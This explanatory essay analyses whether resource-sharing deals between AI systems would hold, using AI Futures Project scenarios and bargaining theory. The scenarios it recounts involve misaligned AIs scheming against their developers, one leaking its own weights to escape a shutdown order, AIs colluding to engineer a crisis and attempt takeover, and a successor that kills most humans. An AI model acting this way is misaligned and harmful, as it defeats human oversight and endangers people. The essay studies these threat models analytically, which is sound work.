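# Resource-sharing deals between AI systems: whether they would hold and why they might break down

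## What the deals are and what they divide

A resource-sharing deal between AI systems is an agreement in which two or more AIs with different goals divide up something they all want, such as computing power, energy or territory in space, and each stops trying to take all of it. They settle because fighting is risky and destructive. States and companies settle for the same reasons, and much of the theory relevant to AI deals comes from studying human bargains. Nobody has yet seen AIs make a deal with stakes this high, so the concrete examples come from scenarios, which are forecasts written as stories. In these scenarios, several very capable AIs exist at once and none can be sure of beating the others.

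### Half of space, a quarter and a quarter

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a deal with exact terms. Steven Veld wrote the scenario at the start of that year as a fellow of MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors in AI alignment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, and his colleague Eli Lifland helped choose the plot turns and broadly agree that they are at least plausible.

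The deal comes at the end of 2027 and has three parties. Agent-4 comes from OpenBrain, a fictional American company. It far outperforms human experts at hacking, biology and AI research, and it is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. The story branches off from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, which attributes the misalignment to OpenBrain's training. That training rewards success at difficult tasks, but it rewards honesty only where the process can check it. The result is an AI with a drive to do research, gain knowledge and resources, and preserve its own power. The AI Futures Project distinguishes plain misalignment from the adversarial kind, which Agent-4 has, where the AI understands that its goals conflict with its developers' goals and schemes against them.

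Deep-2 runs at DeepCent, an invented Chinese company that made it by retraining a stolen OpenBrain model. Deep-2 is misaligned too. Veld describes its goals only vaguely. The model wants to expand into space for its own purposes and cares little about what happens on Earth.

Elara-3 belongs to Elaris Labs, another American company, and in its case the training worked. It serves its developers, and it also serves the US government once the government has moved most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris.

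By late November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are working together. Washington has ordered Agent-4 shut down, but Agent-4 has leaked its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and more than a dozen governments, including Russia, Iran and India, have begun running it. Many countries give it control of drones and missiles. Deep-2 has similar control over much of China's military technology. Even so, the two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Waiting would weaken their position, because the United States has far more computing power and will use that power to improve Elara-3 until neither can compete with it.

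So they push for a crisis. Iran attacks an Elaris datacenter with drones, the United States hits back at Iran's drone infrastructure and then stops, and the world war that would have given the two AIs their opening looks unlikely. The two AIs then secretly propose a settlement to Elara-3. Elara-3 can do as it likes with Earth, which they have little use for. Deep-2 gets rights to 50% of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 holds the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of a government much stronger than any that hosts Agent-4.

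Three quarters of space is a large share for two AIs that would probably lose the war. The AI Futures Project scenario acknowledges this and gives two reasons for it. A war would kill people, which matters to Elara-3 but not to the other two. Elara-3, like the humans it represents, also prefers a smaller share to a gamble in which it might lose everything. The 10% figure is the AIs' own estimate, made before the offer, of their chance of winning. It leaves out the damage they could do while losing, which is most of what they have to bargain with.

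Under the deal, Agent-4 and Deep-2 give up Earth, further weapons building and their chance of having everything. They also betray their human hosts, the Chinese leadership and other authoritarian governments, who find out too late. Elara-3 and the United States give up three quarters of space and, more immediately, a race in which they had just regained the lead.

All the parties have to stand down within months, under a public arms control treaty that accompanies the secret deal, but none of them collects any territory in space for decades. Until then, they rely on promises that a jointly built AI called Consensus-1 is responsible for keeping. If the arrangement breaks down, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are ready to return to their plan for a takeover.

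### The two deals in AI 2027

The older scenario has two endings, and each contains a deal.

In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 despite the warning signs. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. China's DeepCent-2 is also misaligned, with somewhat different goals. In 2028 Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 agree to support each other's interests against the humans. In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, they have a joint successor replace them. The governments believe this successor wants America and China to flourish, but it inherits the goals of both AIs. Each AI gives up its separate position and any chance of controlling the future alone, and in return avoids a war with a dangerous opponent. Humans are not a party to this deal, and in mid-2030 the successor kills nearly all of them.

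In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain catches Agent-4, shuts it down and builds a series of safer models. By April 2028 it has Safer-4, which is aligned, although its developers can't be certain of that. DeepCent-2 is still misaligned. In July 2028 it approaches Safer-4 without its Chinese operators' knowledge and asks what Safer-4 will offer. According to the AI Futures Project, Safer-4 and its American partners are the stronger side, so Safer-4 gets property rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 gives up any say over Earth and will let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few more percent of space. Safer-4 gives up a minority share of space and the option of trying to win outright, which the US president had preferred until then.

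The aligned AI is on the stronger side in both this ending and the 2026 scenario, yet it gets most of space in one and a quarter in the other. Strength alone evidently doesn't determine the terms, even in stories imagined by members of the same small group.

### Why two misaligned AIs are rivals

Misaligned AIs can compete with each other as well as with humans, because "misaligned" describes only how an AI's goals relate to those of its developers. Agent-4 and Deep-2 each want resources for their own projects, and a planet that one of them has covered in its own datacenters is of no use to the other.

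Similar goals don't necessarily help, either. Two AIs that each want to run as much of their own research as possible will compete for the same energy and matter, just as two companies compete when both want to own the same market. An AI has a natural ally only when another AI wants it to do well. Agent-5 wants this for Agent-4, but Agent-4 had to build Agent-5.

In the stories, a common opponent brings misaligned AIs together. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would each probably end up powerless next to the United States without the other. The scenario describes each one's best policy as "cooperate while advantageous, then defect once I can unilaterally seize power". Their partnership lasts because they mix their copies together throughout DeepCent's operations, and because neither can ever seize power alone. The reason to cooperate would disappear if they no longer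 had a common opponent or if one of them pulled far ahead.

AIs from similar training might end up with goals so close that they have little to fight over. Deep-2 and Agent-4 even share an ancestor, since the model DeepCent stole was an early version in Agent-4's line. Neither scenario rules out such similar goals, and Kokotajlo's group says it is very uncertain about which goals such AIs would have. If the two AIs' goals were nearly the same, and were about the state of the world rather than whose projects get the resources, they would hardly need a deal.

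Differences in what the parties value can also make a deal easier. Agent-4 and Deep-2 hardly care about Earth, so they give up very little by handing it to Elara-3's side, which cares about it a great deal. If all three had wanted Earth most of all, the talks would have been much harder.

### The vocabulary, with 100 units

In a simple example, two equally strong parties, A and B, want the same 100 units of a resource, and each cares only about how many units it gets on average. A fight would destroy 20 units and leave the other 80 to the winner, so each side can expect half of 80, or 40, from fighting. This is its *fallback outcome*, which is what it expects to get if there is no deal.

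A and B would both do better with a 50/50 or 58/42 split than by fighting, but B would do better to fight than to accept a 65/35 split. The *bargaining range* is the set of splits that every side prefers to its fallback outcome. Here it runs from just over 40 units for A to just under 60.

Suppose A and B agree to split the 100 units equally. To *defect* is to break the deal, openly or in secret. If A could use the peace to arm itself and seize everything a year later at a cost of 10 units, defecting would bring it 90 units, while keeping the deal would bring it 50. B can work this out on the first day, and A's assurances don't help, since A would give them whether or not it meant them. So B may decide to fight at once for an expected 40 units rather than end up with nothing. Both sides then expect 10 units less than the deal would have given them, though neither has made a mistake. This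 is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it and can't guarantee now that it won't.

A lacks a *credible commitment*, a promise that B has good reason to believe A will keep. One way to get it is *enforcement*. If an outsider could take 50 units from whoever breaks the deal, defecting would leave A with 40, and A would keep its word. The other way is for circumstances to make defecting worse for A than keeping the deal. If A lost 60 units in the seizure instead of 10, it would again end up with 40. A deal that holds this way, without an outsider, is *self-enforcing*.

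All of this applies to the 50/25/25 deal. The fallback outcome for Agent-4 and Deep-2 is a takeover attempt that would probably fail. Elara-3 could defect by growing into a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and then disposing of the other two. Agent-4 and Deep-2 could defect by finishing a decisive weapon, which the AI Futures Project considers the less likely of the two dangers. They could also quarrel over their combined three-quarters share.

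### What a scenario can tell

A scenario is more like a wargame than a measurement. The AI Futures Project calls its task in *AI 2027* "impossible" and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments, companies and AIs, and on comments from more than 100 readers. It says that once the AIs in the story are better than the best humans at most things, guessing their strategy is like trying to predict the moves of a much stronger chess player.

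The dates are the least important part of the scenario. The AI Futures Project reports that its authors' median forecasts ran from 2028 to 2035, and Veld expects much the same dynamics if the events come in 2030 or 2035. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) put real events at roughly 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. That is a respectable record for a forecast of this kind, but it covers only the speed of AI progress. The deals come late in the scenario, and nothing that has happened so far tests them.

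A written-out scenario forces its author to fill in steps that a vague argument can skip. An author who has to explain why Elara-3 accepts a quarter, or what stops it from defecting a month later, quickly finds out whether there is an answer. Readers can then point to the exact step they doubt. For example, in comments published with Veld's story, Kokotajlo says the rush from upheaval to a grand treaty feels "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", although similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises. The United States might instead have kept racing and won, or there might have been a world war.

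The scenarios are not evidence that such deals would hold. In a note to the AI Futures Project scenario, Veld writes that the version in which the deal collapses into world war is also plausible, that it is hard to say which is more likely, and that the version in which the deal holds was chosen largely because it was easier to model. The three deals are also not independent findings, because Veld took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Veld tried other endings but ran into problems with them, and doesn't know whether that reflects a lack of imagination or something real about the world.

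None of these deals is a recommendation, either. The group's later *AI 2040: Plan A* is a proposal (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), but it concerns how humans should slow AI development.

Whether a deal like Veld's would hold depends on several conditions, and if an early one fails, the later ones hardly matter. There has to be a split that leaves every side better off than fighting would, and the sides have to agree on one. Each side has to gain by keeping the deal, even after one of them has grown stronger. If self-interest isn't enough, the AIs need a way to check each other's promises, or a jointly built AI that can enforce them. A deal that rests on a treaty between governments also needs the treaty to last. The behavior of today's AI agents is a first, limited test of some of these conditions.

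## Is there a split that both sides prefer to fighting?

Most disputes have a split that both sides prefer to fighting, because fighting destroys some of what they have. The standard argument comes from political science. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) asks why states ever fight when both know in advance that they will lose something by it. They could have agreed beforehand to whatever division the war produces and kept what the fighting destroyed.

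### Deriving the bargaining range

Suppose that A and B both want a resource worth 1, and call A's share x. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and B wins everything with probability 1 − p. Fighting also causes A a loss of a and B a loss of b, in the same units as the resource. A can then expect p − a from fighting, and B can expect 1 − p − b.

A prefers a settlement to war when x is greater than p − a. B receives 1 − x, so B prefers the settlement when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, that is, when x is less than p + b. Any share for A between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both sides. This bargaining range is a + b wide, which is the total amount that fighting would waste. As long as fighting would waste something, the range can't be empty.

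For example, suppose the resource is 100 units, A would win a war 70% of the time, and fighting would use up 10 units of A's resources and 15 of B's. A expects 70 − 10 = 60 units from fighting, and B expects 30 − 15 = 15. Both therefore prefer a deal to fighting if A gets between 60 and 85 units and B gets the rest. An equal split is outside that range because A would do better to fight than to accept 50.

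In this formula, a and b measure each side's losses from war relative to the stakes. If A and B fought the same war with the same losses over a prize ten times as valuable, a and b would be a tenth as large and the range a tenth as wide. When AIs are dividing up galaxies, a war that ruins a planet is almost no loss, relative to the stakes, to a party that cares only about how much of the universe it ends up with.

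Fearon's result needs three assumptions. First, there has to be a true probability that A would win, even if the sides disagree about what it is. Private information can cause such a disagreement and so hide the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting. Second, neither side can have a taste for gambling. Third, the prize has to be divisible. Fearon considers all three assumptions fairly undemanding for states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same model to AIs and humans and finds that the main dangers are poor information and commitment problems.

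The formula also leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that states may have to keep paying for the forces that deter an attack, and may prefer to fight if that spending exceeds the expected cost of eliminating the threat. The range shrinks by whatever the two sides spend on keeping the peace, and it disappears if peace costs more than war. In the 50/25/25 scenario, peace begins with shutting down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power and with mass surveillance. That is painful, but much less harmful than a world war, and the worst of it lasts only months.

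A split that both sides prefer to fighting can still be a bad outcome. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes what a party would get if bargaining failed from what it would have if the other party didn't exist. Bargaining guarantees only the first. Under the 50/25/25 deal, humans keep a quarter of a universe they might otherwise have had to themselves, though this can still be better than war.

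### Testing the 50/25/25 deal

Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of a successful takeover at 10%. We first count only space, value every part of it equally, and assume that Elara-3's side wins whenever the takeover fails.

War is then worth at most 10% of space to Agent-4 and Deep-2 combined, while the deal gives them 75%. They would have gained from any offer above 10%, so they have a clear reason to accept.

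Elara-3's side gives up a 90% chance of winning everything for a guaranteed 25%. If war left all of space intact, the deal would be much worse than fighting. To make the deal at least as good, war would have to destroy at least 72% of what Elara-3's side would win, since 90% of the remaining 28% is about 25%. A war on Earth could kill billions of people and delay expansion into space by decades, but it would do almost no damage to the galaxies.

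The gap is just as clear under a common rule of thumb. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, rational sides should split what they are fighting over roughly in proportion to their military strength. That would give Agent-4 and Deep-2 about a tenth of space.

So the explanation has to come from what Elara-3's side cares about. The AI Futures Project scenario cites that side's dislike of risk and of killing, but doesn't quantify either. The table shows how strong each would have to be. The last three rows assume that all of space is worth 100, that war doesn't damage it, and that a successful takeover leaves Elara-3's side with nothing, on Earth or elsewhere.

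| What Elara-3's side values | When the deal beats war |
|---|---|
| Space only, in proportion to its size | War destroys at least 72% of the space it wins |
| Space only, by the square root of its size | War destroys at least 69% of the space it wins |
| Space and Earth, if victory leaves Earth unharmed | Earth is worth more than 650 |
| Space and Earth, if victory costs half of Earth's value | Earth is worth more than about 118 |
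| Space and Earth, if victory costs all of Earth's value | Earth is worth more than 65 |

Ordinary risk aversion barely helps. Under the square-root rule, a quarter of space is worth half as much as the whole. That is a fairly strong preference for a safe share, but it lowers the required destruction only from 72% to 69%, because the same rule also makes Elara-3's side care less about the damage. If that side wins a universe with 31% of the resources left, it still has more than half of the value.

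If a quarter of space is worth at least 90% as much to humans as all of it, the deal beats war even when war destroys nothing. This is a much stronger assumption, but a quarter of the reachable universe is far more than humans could use for a very long time. In Mohseni's model, humans' payoff rises quickly at first and then levels off (1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share and s sets how quickly). On that curve, a quarter is worth 90% of the whole if the first 7.5% of space provides half of the total value.

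Earth and the people on it matter more than the shape of the curve. Suppose a war would destroy half of Earth's value even if Elara-3's side won. The deal gives that side all of Earth plus 25. War gives it a 90% chance of getting all of space, worth 100, plus half of Earth's value. The deal is better if Earth is worth more than about 118, or slightly more than all of space. Most people would probably say Earth is worth far more than that, and a government that answers to living voters would probably agree.

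If victory were bloodless, however, Earth would have to be worth six and a half times as much as space for Elara-3's side to prefer the deal. The deal would then only protect that side from the 10% chance of losing everything, and three quarters of space is a lot to give up for that protection. The main reason for the deal is therefore the weapons that Agent-4 and Deep-2 could use even in defeat.

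The 90% figure for Elara-3's side is also too high, because a failed takeover that released several engineered viruses might leave no winner. With only a 50% chance of winning, that side would be better off taking the deal if war destroyed more than half of space, even if Earth were worth nothing to it. With a chance below 25%, it would be better off taking the deal even if war destroyed nothing.

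The deal can therefore be inside the bargaining range, but only for a side with particular values, such as caring mainly about Earth and the people alive now. It is a serious mistake for a side that values every galaxy equally and believes the 90% figure. It is hardest to explain why Elara-3's side would accept, and even a good explanation shows only that it should take 25% rather than fight. By the same reasoning, it would have accepted 60% or 80% more readily, and Agent-4 and Deep-2 should have accepted those offers too.

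### How the AIs' goals shape the range

The AI Futures Project scenario describes Agent-4 and Deep-2 as closer to risk-neutral than most humans. They value additional resources roughly linearly, so the last galaxy is worth about as much to them as the first, and they would accept a high risk of annihilation to control entire galaxies. Such parties can still bargain, because Fearon's formula applies to them without modification.

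Diminishing returns widen the range of splits that both sides prefer to fighting. An AI that needs one star system to finish its project gains little from a second, so it has little reason to risk the first in a war. Fearon points out that when both sides are risk-averse, such splits exist even if fighting uses up or destroys no resources.

There may be no split that both AIs prefer to fighting if they have increasing returns to resources, meaning that each additional unit is worth more to them than the last. Suppose two equally strong AIs each value a share by its square, so that half of the resources is worth only a quarter as much as all of them. If a war would destroy 20% of the resources and leave the rest to the winner, each AI's expected value from fighting is 0.5 × 0.8², or 0.32. Each would need about 57% of the total to do as well peacefully, so no split can satisfy both. An AI might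 value resources this way if its project were useless until nearly complete, or if it cared above all about having no rival.

When the parties want different things, there are more splits that both prefer to fighting. Suppose A values Earth at 80 and deep space at 20, and B values them the other way round. If they cut both in half, each gets 50. If A takes Earth and B takes deep space, each gets 80, so both can still prefer this to war even if they misjudge each other's strength quite badly. In the 50/25/25 deal, this kind of trade is harder to make in the early years, because an AI that wants only deep space will still want energy and metal on Earth to build its first factories and rockets.

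An insatiable AI, one that always wants more, may still be possible to bargain with, since it will take a guaranteed 75% over a 10% chance of 100%. But in Mohseni's model, an AI that no longer needs anything from humans and doesn't care about them will give up at most the fraction of its output that humans could destroy. If people could destroy 2% of that output but needed 5% of all resources to live as well as they did before AI, no deal the AI would accept could give them their old standard of living. They might still accept 1% or 2%, because a lost war would leave them with even less. Mohseni assumes, rather than proves, that the damage humans can do shrinks relative to what a more capable AI produces. The assumption seems reasonable for a conflict in which only one side can build in space.

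Some goals depend on what happens everywhere, including in a rival's territory. An AI that wants a certain kind of experiment never to happen anywhere gets little from owning half of space if its rival runs the experiments in the other half. It might get the rival to accept a ban by offering more territory, which would make a split workable again. But if no amount of territory would persuade the rival, and the first AI would rather fight than allow the experiments, dividing space won't settle the dispute.

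### When there are three sides

Fearon's proof covers two sides, and the 50/25/25 deal has three parties. Whether this matters depends on what they are disputing.

*More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop 2016) models three states that disagree over a policy, with full information and promises that always hold. Each state's preferred policy is a point on a line. In one case, three equally strong states prefer 0, 0.5 and 1, and war costs the first state 0.125 and the third 0.1. The first state can attack the second and expect an average policy of 0.25, so it refuses any compromise above 0.375. The third can attack the first and expect 0.5, so it refuses anything below 0.4. No policy satisfies both, even though any two of the states could have settled on their own.

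The remaining state may prevent a war by threatening to join it. In Gallop's simulation, about 1% of almost 6.9 million combinations of strengths, costs and preferences end in war. When three sides are dividing a good and each wants as much of it as possible, a peaceful split exists. That is reassuring if AIs want territory, but less so if each AI wants to decide what everyone else may do.

*Multiple Threats to Peace* (Ray, 2010) finds nearly the opposite, that in its model of a society, divisible prizes are the dangerous ones. The society can always buy off one group that is considering a fight. But many different groups could form, by region, class or religion, and there may be no division of the money that satisfies all of them at once. This can happen even when everybody has full information and keeps their promises.

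The difference comes from who can fight whom. Suppose three AIs are equally strong, a war destroys 10 of 100 units, and any two of them together would beat the third 90% of the time. A pair that attacks can expect 81 units, which is 90% of the 90 that remain, so a stable split has to give every pair at least 81. The three pairs' shares would then have to add up to at least 243 units, but they can only add up to 200, because each AI belongs to two pairs and its share is counted twice. Whatever the split, some pair could expect to gain by attacking the third AI.

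If two AIs together were only as strong as the sum of their separate strengths, they would win only two thirds of the time and get 60 units on average. An equal three-way split would then be safe, because no pair would gain by fighting. So the danger depends on how much extra strength two AIs gain by joining forces.

In the scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 bargain as a bloc, so it is reasonable to test the deal as if it had two sides, but that test covers only one possible war. Elara-3 and Deep-2 could also combine to take Agent-4's quarter of space, or Elara-3 and Agent-4 could combine against Deep-2, which holds half. Agent-4 runs in more than a dozen countries and would be hard to eliminate, which helps protect it. But the scenario gives no odds for either of these wars, so it isn't possible to say whether the 50/25/25 split is safe against every pair.

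### Indivisible prizes and the lottery contract

If both AIs want sole control of the future, no share will satisfy either of them, and Fearon's third assumption fails.

Fearon doubts that many prizes are really indivisible, because states can offer money, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. Mafia dons have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families, apparently to avoid destructive wars. Powell adds that a war over an indivisible prize is itself a lottery, but one in which both sides suffer large losses from the fighting. If they instead drew lots with the same odds, each would have the same chance of winning without those losses. Drawing lots also works for the gamblers in the earlier example, who each needed 57% of the resources. A fair draw for everything is worth 0.5 to each of them, compared with 0.32 from war.

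Gatlen Culp, in a response to *AI 2027*, proposes a lottery contract between Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI. Culp thinks the joint successor they build in the original story would be extremely difficult to make, partly because an AI's values are tied to the rest of its architecture and may be very hard to extract. A lottery avoids this problem because the winner keeps its own goals and the loser disappears.

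| | If they fight | If they draw lots |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent's AI takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both are destroyed | 50% | 0% |

The figures are Culp's illustration, not a forecast. Agent-5 is four times as likely to win in both columns, but the lottery removes the 50% chance that both AIs are destroyed, so each AI's chance of winning doubles. Agent-5 should accept any lottery that gives it more than a 40% chance, and DeepCent's AI should accept any that gives it more than 10%, so the bargaining range for Agent-5's chance runs from 40% to 90%.

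Whichever AI loses the draw has a reason to break the deal. Suppose DeepCent's AI loses. Before the draw it had a 20% chance of controlling the future, and if it keeps its word, it now has none. If it fights instead, it still has its original 10% chance of winning, provided the balance of power hasn't changed. Agent-5 would have even more reason to refuse if it lost, since it would be choosing between deletion and a 40% chance of winning. Each AI can see this before signing, so neither has much reason to hold a draw that the other will ignore if it loses.

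Culp raises the problem that something has to make sure the loser is deleted without giving either AI the means to delete the other first. There is no stronger third party to do this. Copies make deletion even harder to ensure, because an AI that has leaked its weights, as Agent-4 did, can delete every copy of itself that its rival knows about and still survive.

Powell compares such lotteries to binding arbitration, which saves both sides the cost of a court case only if the loser can't go to court anyway. He concludes that even when a prize is indivisible, there are still agreements that both sides prefer to fighting, but they lack a way to commit to them.

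The Mafia's lotteries were easier to uphold because a family that lost one construction contract could hope to win the next, so it had something to lose by starting a war, while an AI that faces deletion does not. Culp's contract would be easier to keep if the loser received a consolation prize at least as good as its chances in a fight, which in this example means 10% of the resources for DeepCent's AI or 40% for Agent-5. But that works only if the loser values a partial share, and two AIs that both value partial shares could divide the resources without a lottery.

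## Can the sides agree on one split?

A wide bargaining range makes war unnecessary, but it also gives the sides more to argue about. Agent-4 and Deep-2, the two rebel AIs, would accept anything above 10% of space. If a war would leave Elara-3's side with nothing, that side would accept almost anything too, leaving 90% of space in dispute.

In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges compares this kind of problem to two people who want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky, but both would rather go together to either concert than go alone. If they choose without knowing the other's choice, they may end up at different concerts. Being smarter doesn't help, because either choice is sensible as long as the other person makes it too.

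### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash proposed a rule for picking one split. Each side's gain is the value of its share minus the value of what it would get without a deal, and the rule picks the split that maximizes the product of the two gains. It is the only rule that never picks a split when another would be better for both sides, treats sides in identical positions the same, gives the same answer whatever units each side uses to measure value, and keeps its answer when splits it didn't pick become unavailable.

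In the running example, r is the rebels' share. If both sides value space in proportion to its size, the rebels gain r − 0.1 and Elara-3's side gains 1 − r. The product (r − 0.1)(1 − r) is largest when r = 0.55. That gives the rebels the 10% they could expect from fighting plus half of the remaining 90%.

If Elara-3's side is risk-averse and follows the square-root rule, the product becomes (r − 0.1)√(1 − r), which is largest when r = 0.7. The rebels now get 70%, although their weapons and odds have not changed.

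The more risk-averse side gets a smaller share because it is less willing to risk the talks collapsing in order to gain more. At a 55/45 split, the rebels would accept up to a 2.2% risk of collapse to gain one more point, while Elara-3's side would accept only 1.1%. The rebels can therefore hold out for more, and the split moves in their favor until both sides would accept the same risk for another point, which happens at 70/30.

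Giving Elara-3's side a fallback of nothing is pessimistic, because it assumes that a failed takeover leaves nobody able to use space. The table shows what Nash's solution gives the rebels if Elara-3's side instead has some chance of winning all of space intact. The rebels' own chance of winning is held at 10%.

| Chance that Elara-3's side wins a war | Rebels' share if Elara-3's side has linear values | Rebels' share if it has square-root values |
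|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 70% |
| 50% | 30% | 45% |
| 90% | 10% | 15% |

The rebels are equally able to win a war in every row, so the difference comes from how much they can worsen the war's outcome for the other side. With linear values, every point they take off Elara-3's fallback gets them half a point of space, so they could ask for much more than their strength seems to warrant. This also gives a weak side a reason to make war as destructive as possible. Nash's solution takes the fallback outcome as given, so it doesn't settle whether the rebels would carry out an attack that ruined everyone.

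None of these figures reaches the 75% in the scenario, but they leave out Earth. Suppose a lost war would cost Elara-3's side Earth as well as space, and that Earth is worth 40% as much to it as all of space. Any deal would let Elara-3's side keep Earth, which the rebels don't want. Nash's solution then gives the rebels exactly 75% of space, even if neither side is averse to risk. If Earth is worth 90% as much as space or more, the rebels get all of space and Elara-3's side keeps only Earth.

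### Rival ideas of fairness

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another reasonable rule, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have made. With square-root values for Elara-3's side and a fallback of nothing, this rule gives the rebels about 66% of space, compared with 70% under Nash's. If the rebels insist on Nash's rule and Elara-3's side insists on Kalai and Smorodinsky's, they demand 70% and 34%. Those demands add up to 104%, though each side can honestly say that it is only asking for what is fair.

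If the sides try to agree on a rule first, they face another bargaining problem, because each rule favors one of them. Torges argues that this can go on without end. A side might risk such a bad fallback over four points because it has committed itself to refusing unfair offers, which protects it from exploitation in other negotiations. An AI could pick up such a commitment by imitating people, or by training against opponents that took advantage of weakness.

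People from different societies propose different splits. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Torges cites experiments by Henrich and colleagues in which Western students' average offers were typically 42% to 48%. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25% to 57%. AIs trained separately by different companies could differ similarly, since each would have learned to make deals with the partners it met in training.

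Torges thinks AI developers may find it easier to agree on a common approach now than their AIs will later. The developers don't yet know which rule would favor them, but they know they want to avoid a disaster. AIs might also reason their way to a rule they can all accept. That seems likely enough when the rules are four points apart, but less likely when they are 40 points apart and one side has already promised its government the larger share.

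### Bluffing and secret weapons

Two sides that accept Nash's solution still need to know each other's fallback outcomes. Fearon argues that states know things about their own strength and resolve that their opponents don't, and that each has a reason to exaggerate both, because a side that seems stronger gets a better offer.

For example, suppose Elara-3's side makes a single offer to the rebels over 100 units, and war would leave each side 10 units worse off. Weak rebels would win 20% of the time, so they can expect 10 units from fighting. Strong rebels would win half the time and can expect 40. Both kinds would accept an offer of 40, which leaves Elara-3's side with 60. An offer of 10 leaves it with 90 if the rebels are weak. If they are strong, they will fight, and Elara-3's side can expect only 40.

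If Elara-3's side thinks there is a 70% chance that the rebels are weak, the low offer is worth 75 on average, compared with 60 for the high one. It therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 30% chance of war. Strong rebels would like to warn it that they are strong, but weak rebels would give the same warning to get 40 instead of 10, so Elara-3's side has no reason to believe the warning.

The rebels could prove how strong they are, but doing so can weaken them. If Agent-4 had secret access to American drones, it would have to reveal the access to prove it, and Elara-3 would then cut it off. If proof carried no such risk, strong rebels would always provide it, and Elara-3's side would take silence as a sign of weakness.

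*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies a case in which Country 1 doesn't know whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 could let inspectors in to check, but they would also find out which of two places is its weak point, and Country 1 could then attack it. Without that information, Country 1 would have to guess where to strike, and a wrong guess would do it too much harm for the attempt to be worthwhile. A strong Country 2 may therefore keep the inspectors out and end up in a war that both countries would rather have avoided.

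The proposed remedy is for each side to commit to what it will do and reveal, depending on what the other side has committed to. Country 2 could commit to admitting the inspectors only if Country 1 has committed to leaving the weak point alone and offering a split that fits what the inspectors find. Otherwise, Country 2 reveals nothing and punishes Country 1. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such commitments, two or more sides can reach any feasible outcome that each of them prefers to being punished, and no side then gains by switching to a different commitment. These outcomes include all the efficient ones, in which no side could do better without another doing worse.

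The proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that each side can stay silent but can't reveal anything false, and that each side's commitments control its behavior and are visible to everyone. It also assumes that the sides start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of opponent is, and that they share a source of random numbers they trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no current AI or human institution has the necessary abilities.

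An AI that opens its code for inspection may give away its secrets. One proposal is for the AIs to place copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies would examine each other in full and report only what the commitments allow, and the box would delete everything if one of them tried to send out more. Separately developed AIs might still be unable to understand each other's commitments.

With all of this in place, Elara-3's side could learn how strong the rebels are without learning how to disarm them. The two sides would still have to choose a split, because the theorem applies whether the rebels' share is 55% or 75%.

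### How demands get locked in

DiGiovanni's later paper, *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026), leaves private information aside and looks at how two AIs might commit themselves to incompatible demands. It divides bargaining into two phases, before and after time T, the first moment at which each AI knows exactly which bargaining program the other has committed to. A bargaining program is a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail, and it can take the other side's program into account.

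Before T, an AI can do three things, in any order and any number of times. It can make a partial commitment, which rules out some programs without choosing one. For example, it might promise never to accept less than half, or hand its remaining decisions to a successor with known values. It can open or close an information channel, such as a server both sides trust, through which it learns the other side's commitments. Finally, it can prepare by thinking more or developing better ways to make its promises believable.

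An AI may want to close the channel through which it observes the other side, so that the other side can't influence it. Suppose Alice plans to follow a sophisticated program but can't yet prove that she will. Before she can, Bob might commit to a very high demand, expecting Alice to see it and give in. If Alice can show that she isn't looking, Bob has less reason to do this. But Bob can close his channel too, and then neither sees what the other is doing.

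After T, the programs take over. Each AI reports its demand and what it will do if they can't agree. If Alice wants 50% and Bob will take 30%, they divide the resource. If Alice has locked in a demand for 50% and Bob one for 70%, their demands add up to 120%, and each does what it said it would do, which may be to go to war.

Even flexible programs can fail to agree. In DiGiovanni's example, Alice demands everything if she can prove that Bob would give in, and otherwise accepts no less than 50%. She could add a clause that lowers her demand whenever it clashes with Bob's, but if Bob expects such a clause, he has good reason to demand more. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AIs, makes this point in its research agenda of April 2026. An AI that would back down in a clash may therefore decide that it is safer to be inflexible.

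DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully believable and that only two AIs bargain at a time, so neither has to think about its reputation with others. The model allows the AIs to guess each other's programs wrongly, which is why two careful AIs can end up demanding 50% and 70%. It shows that such a failure is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### Commitment races

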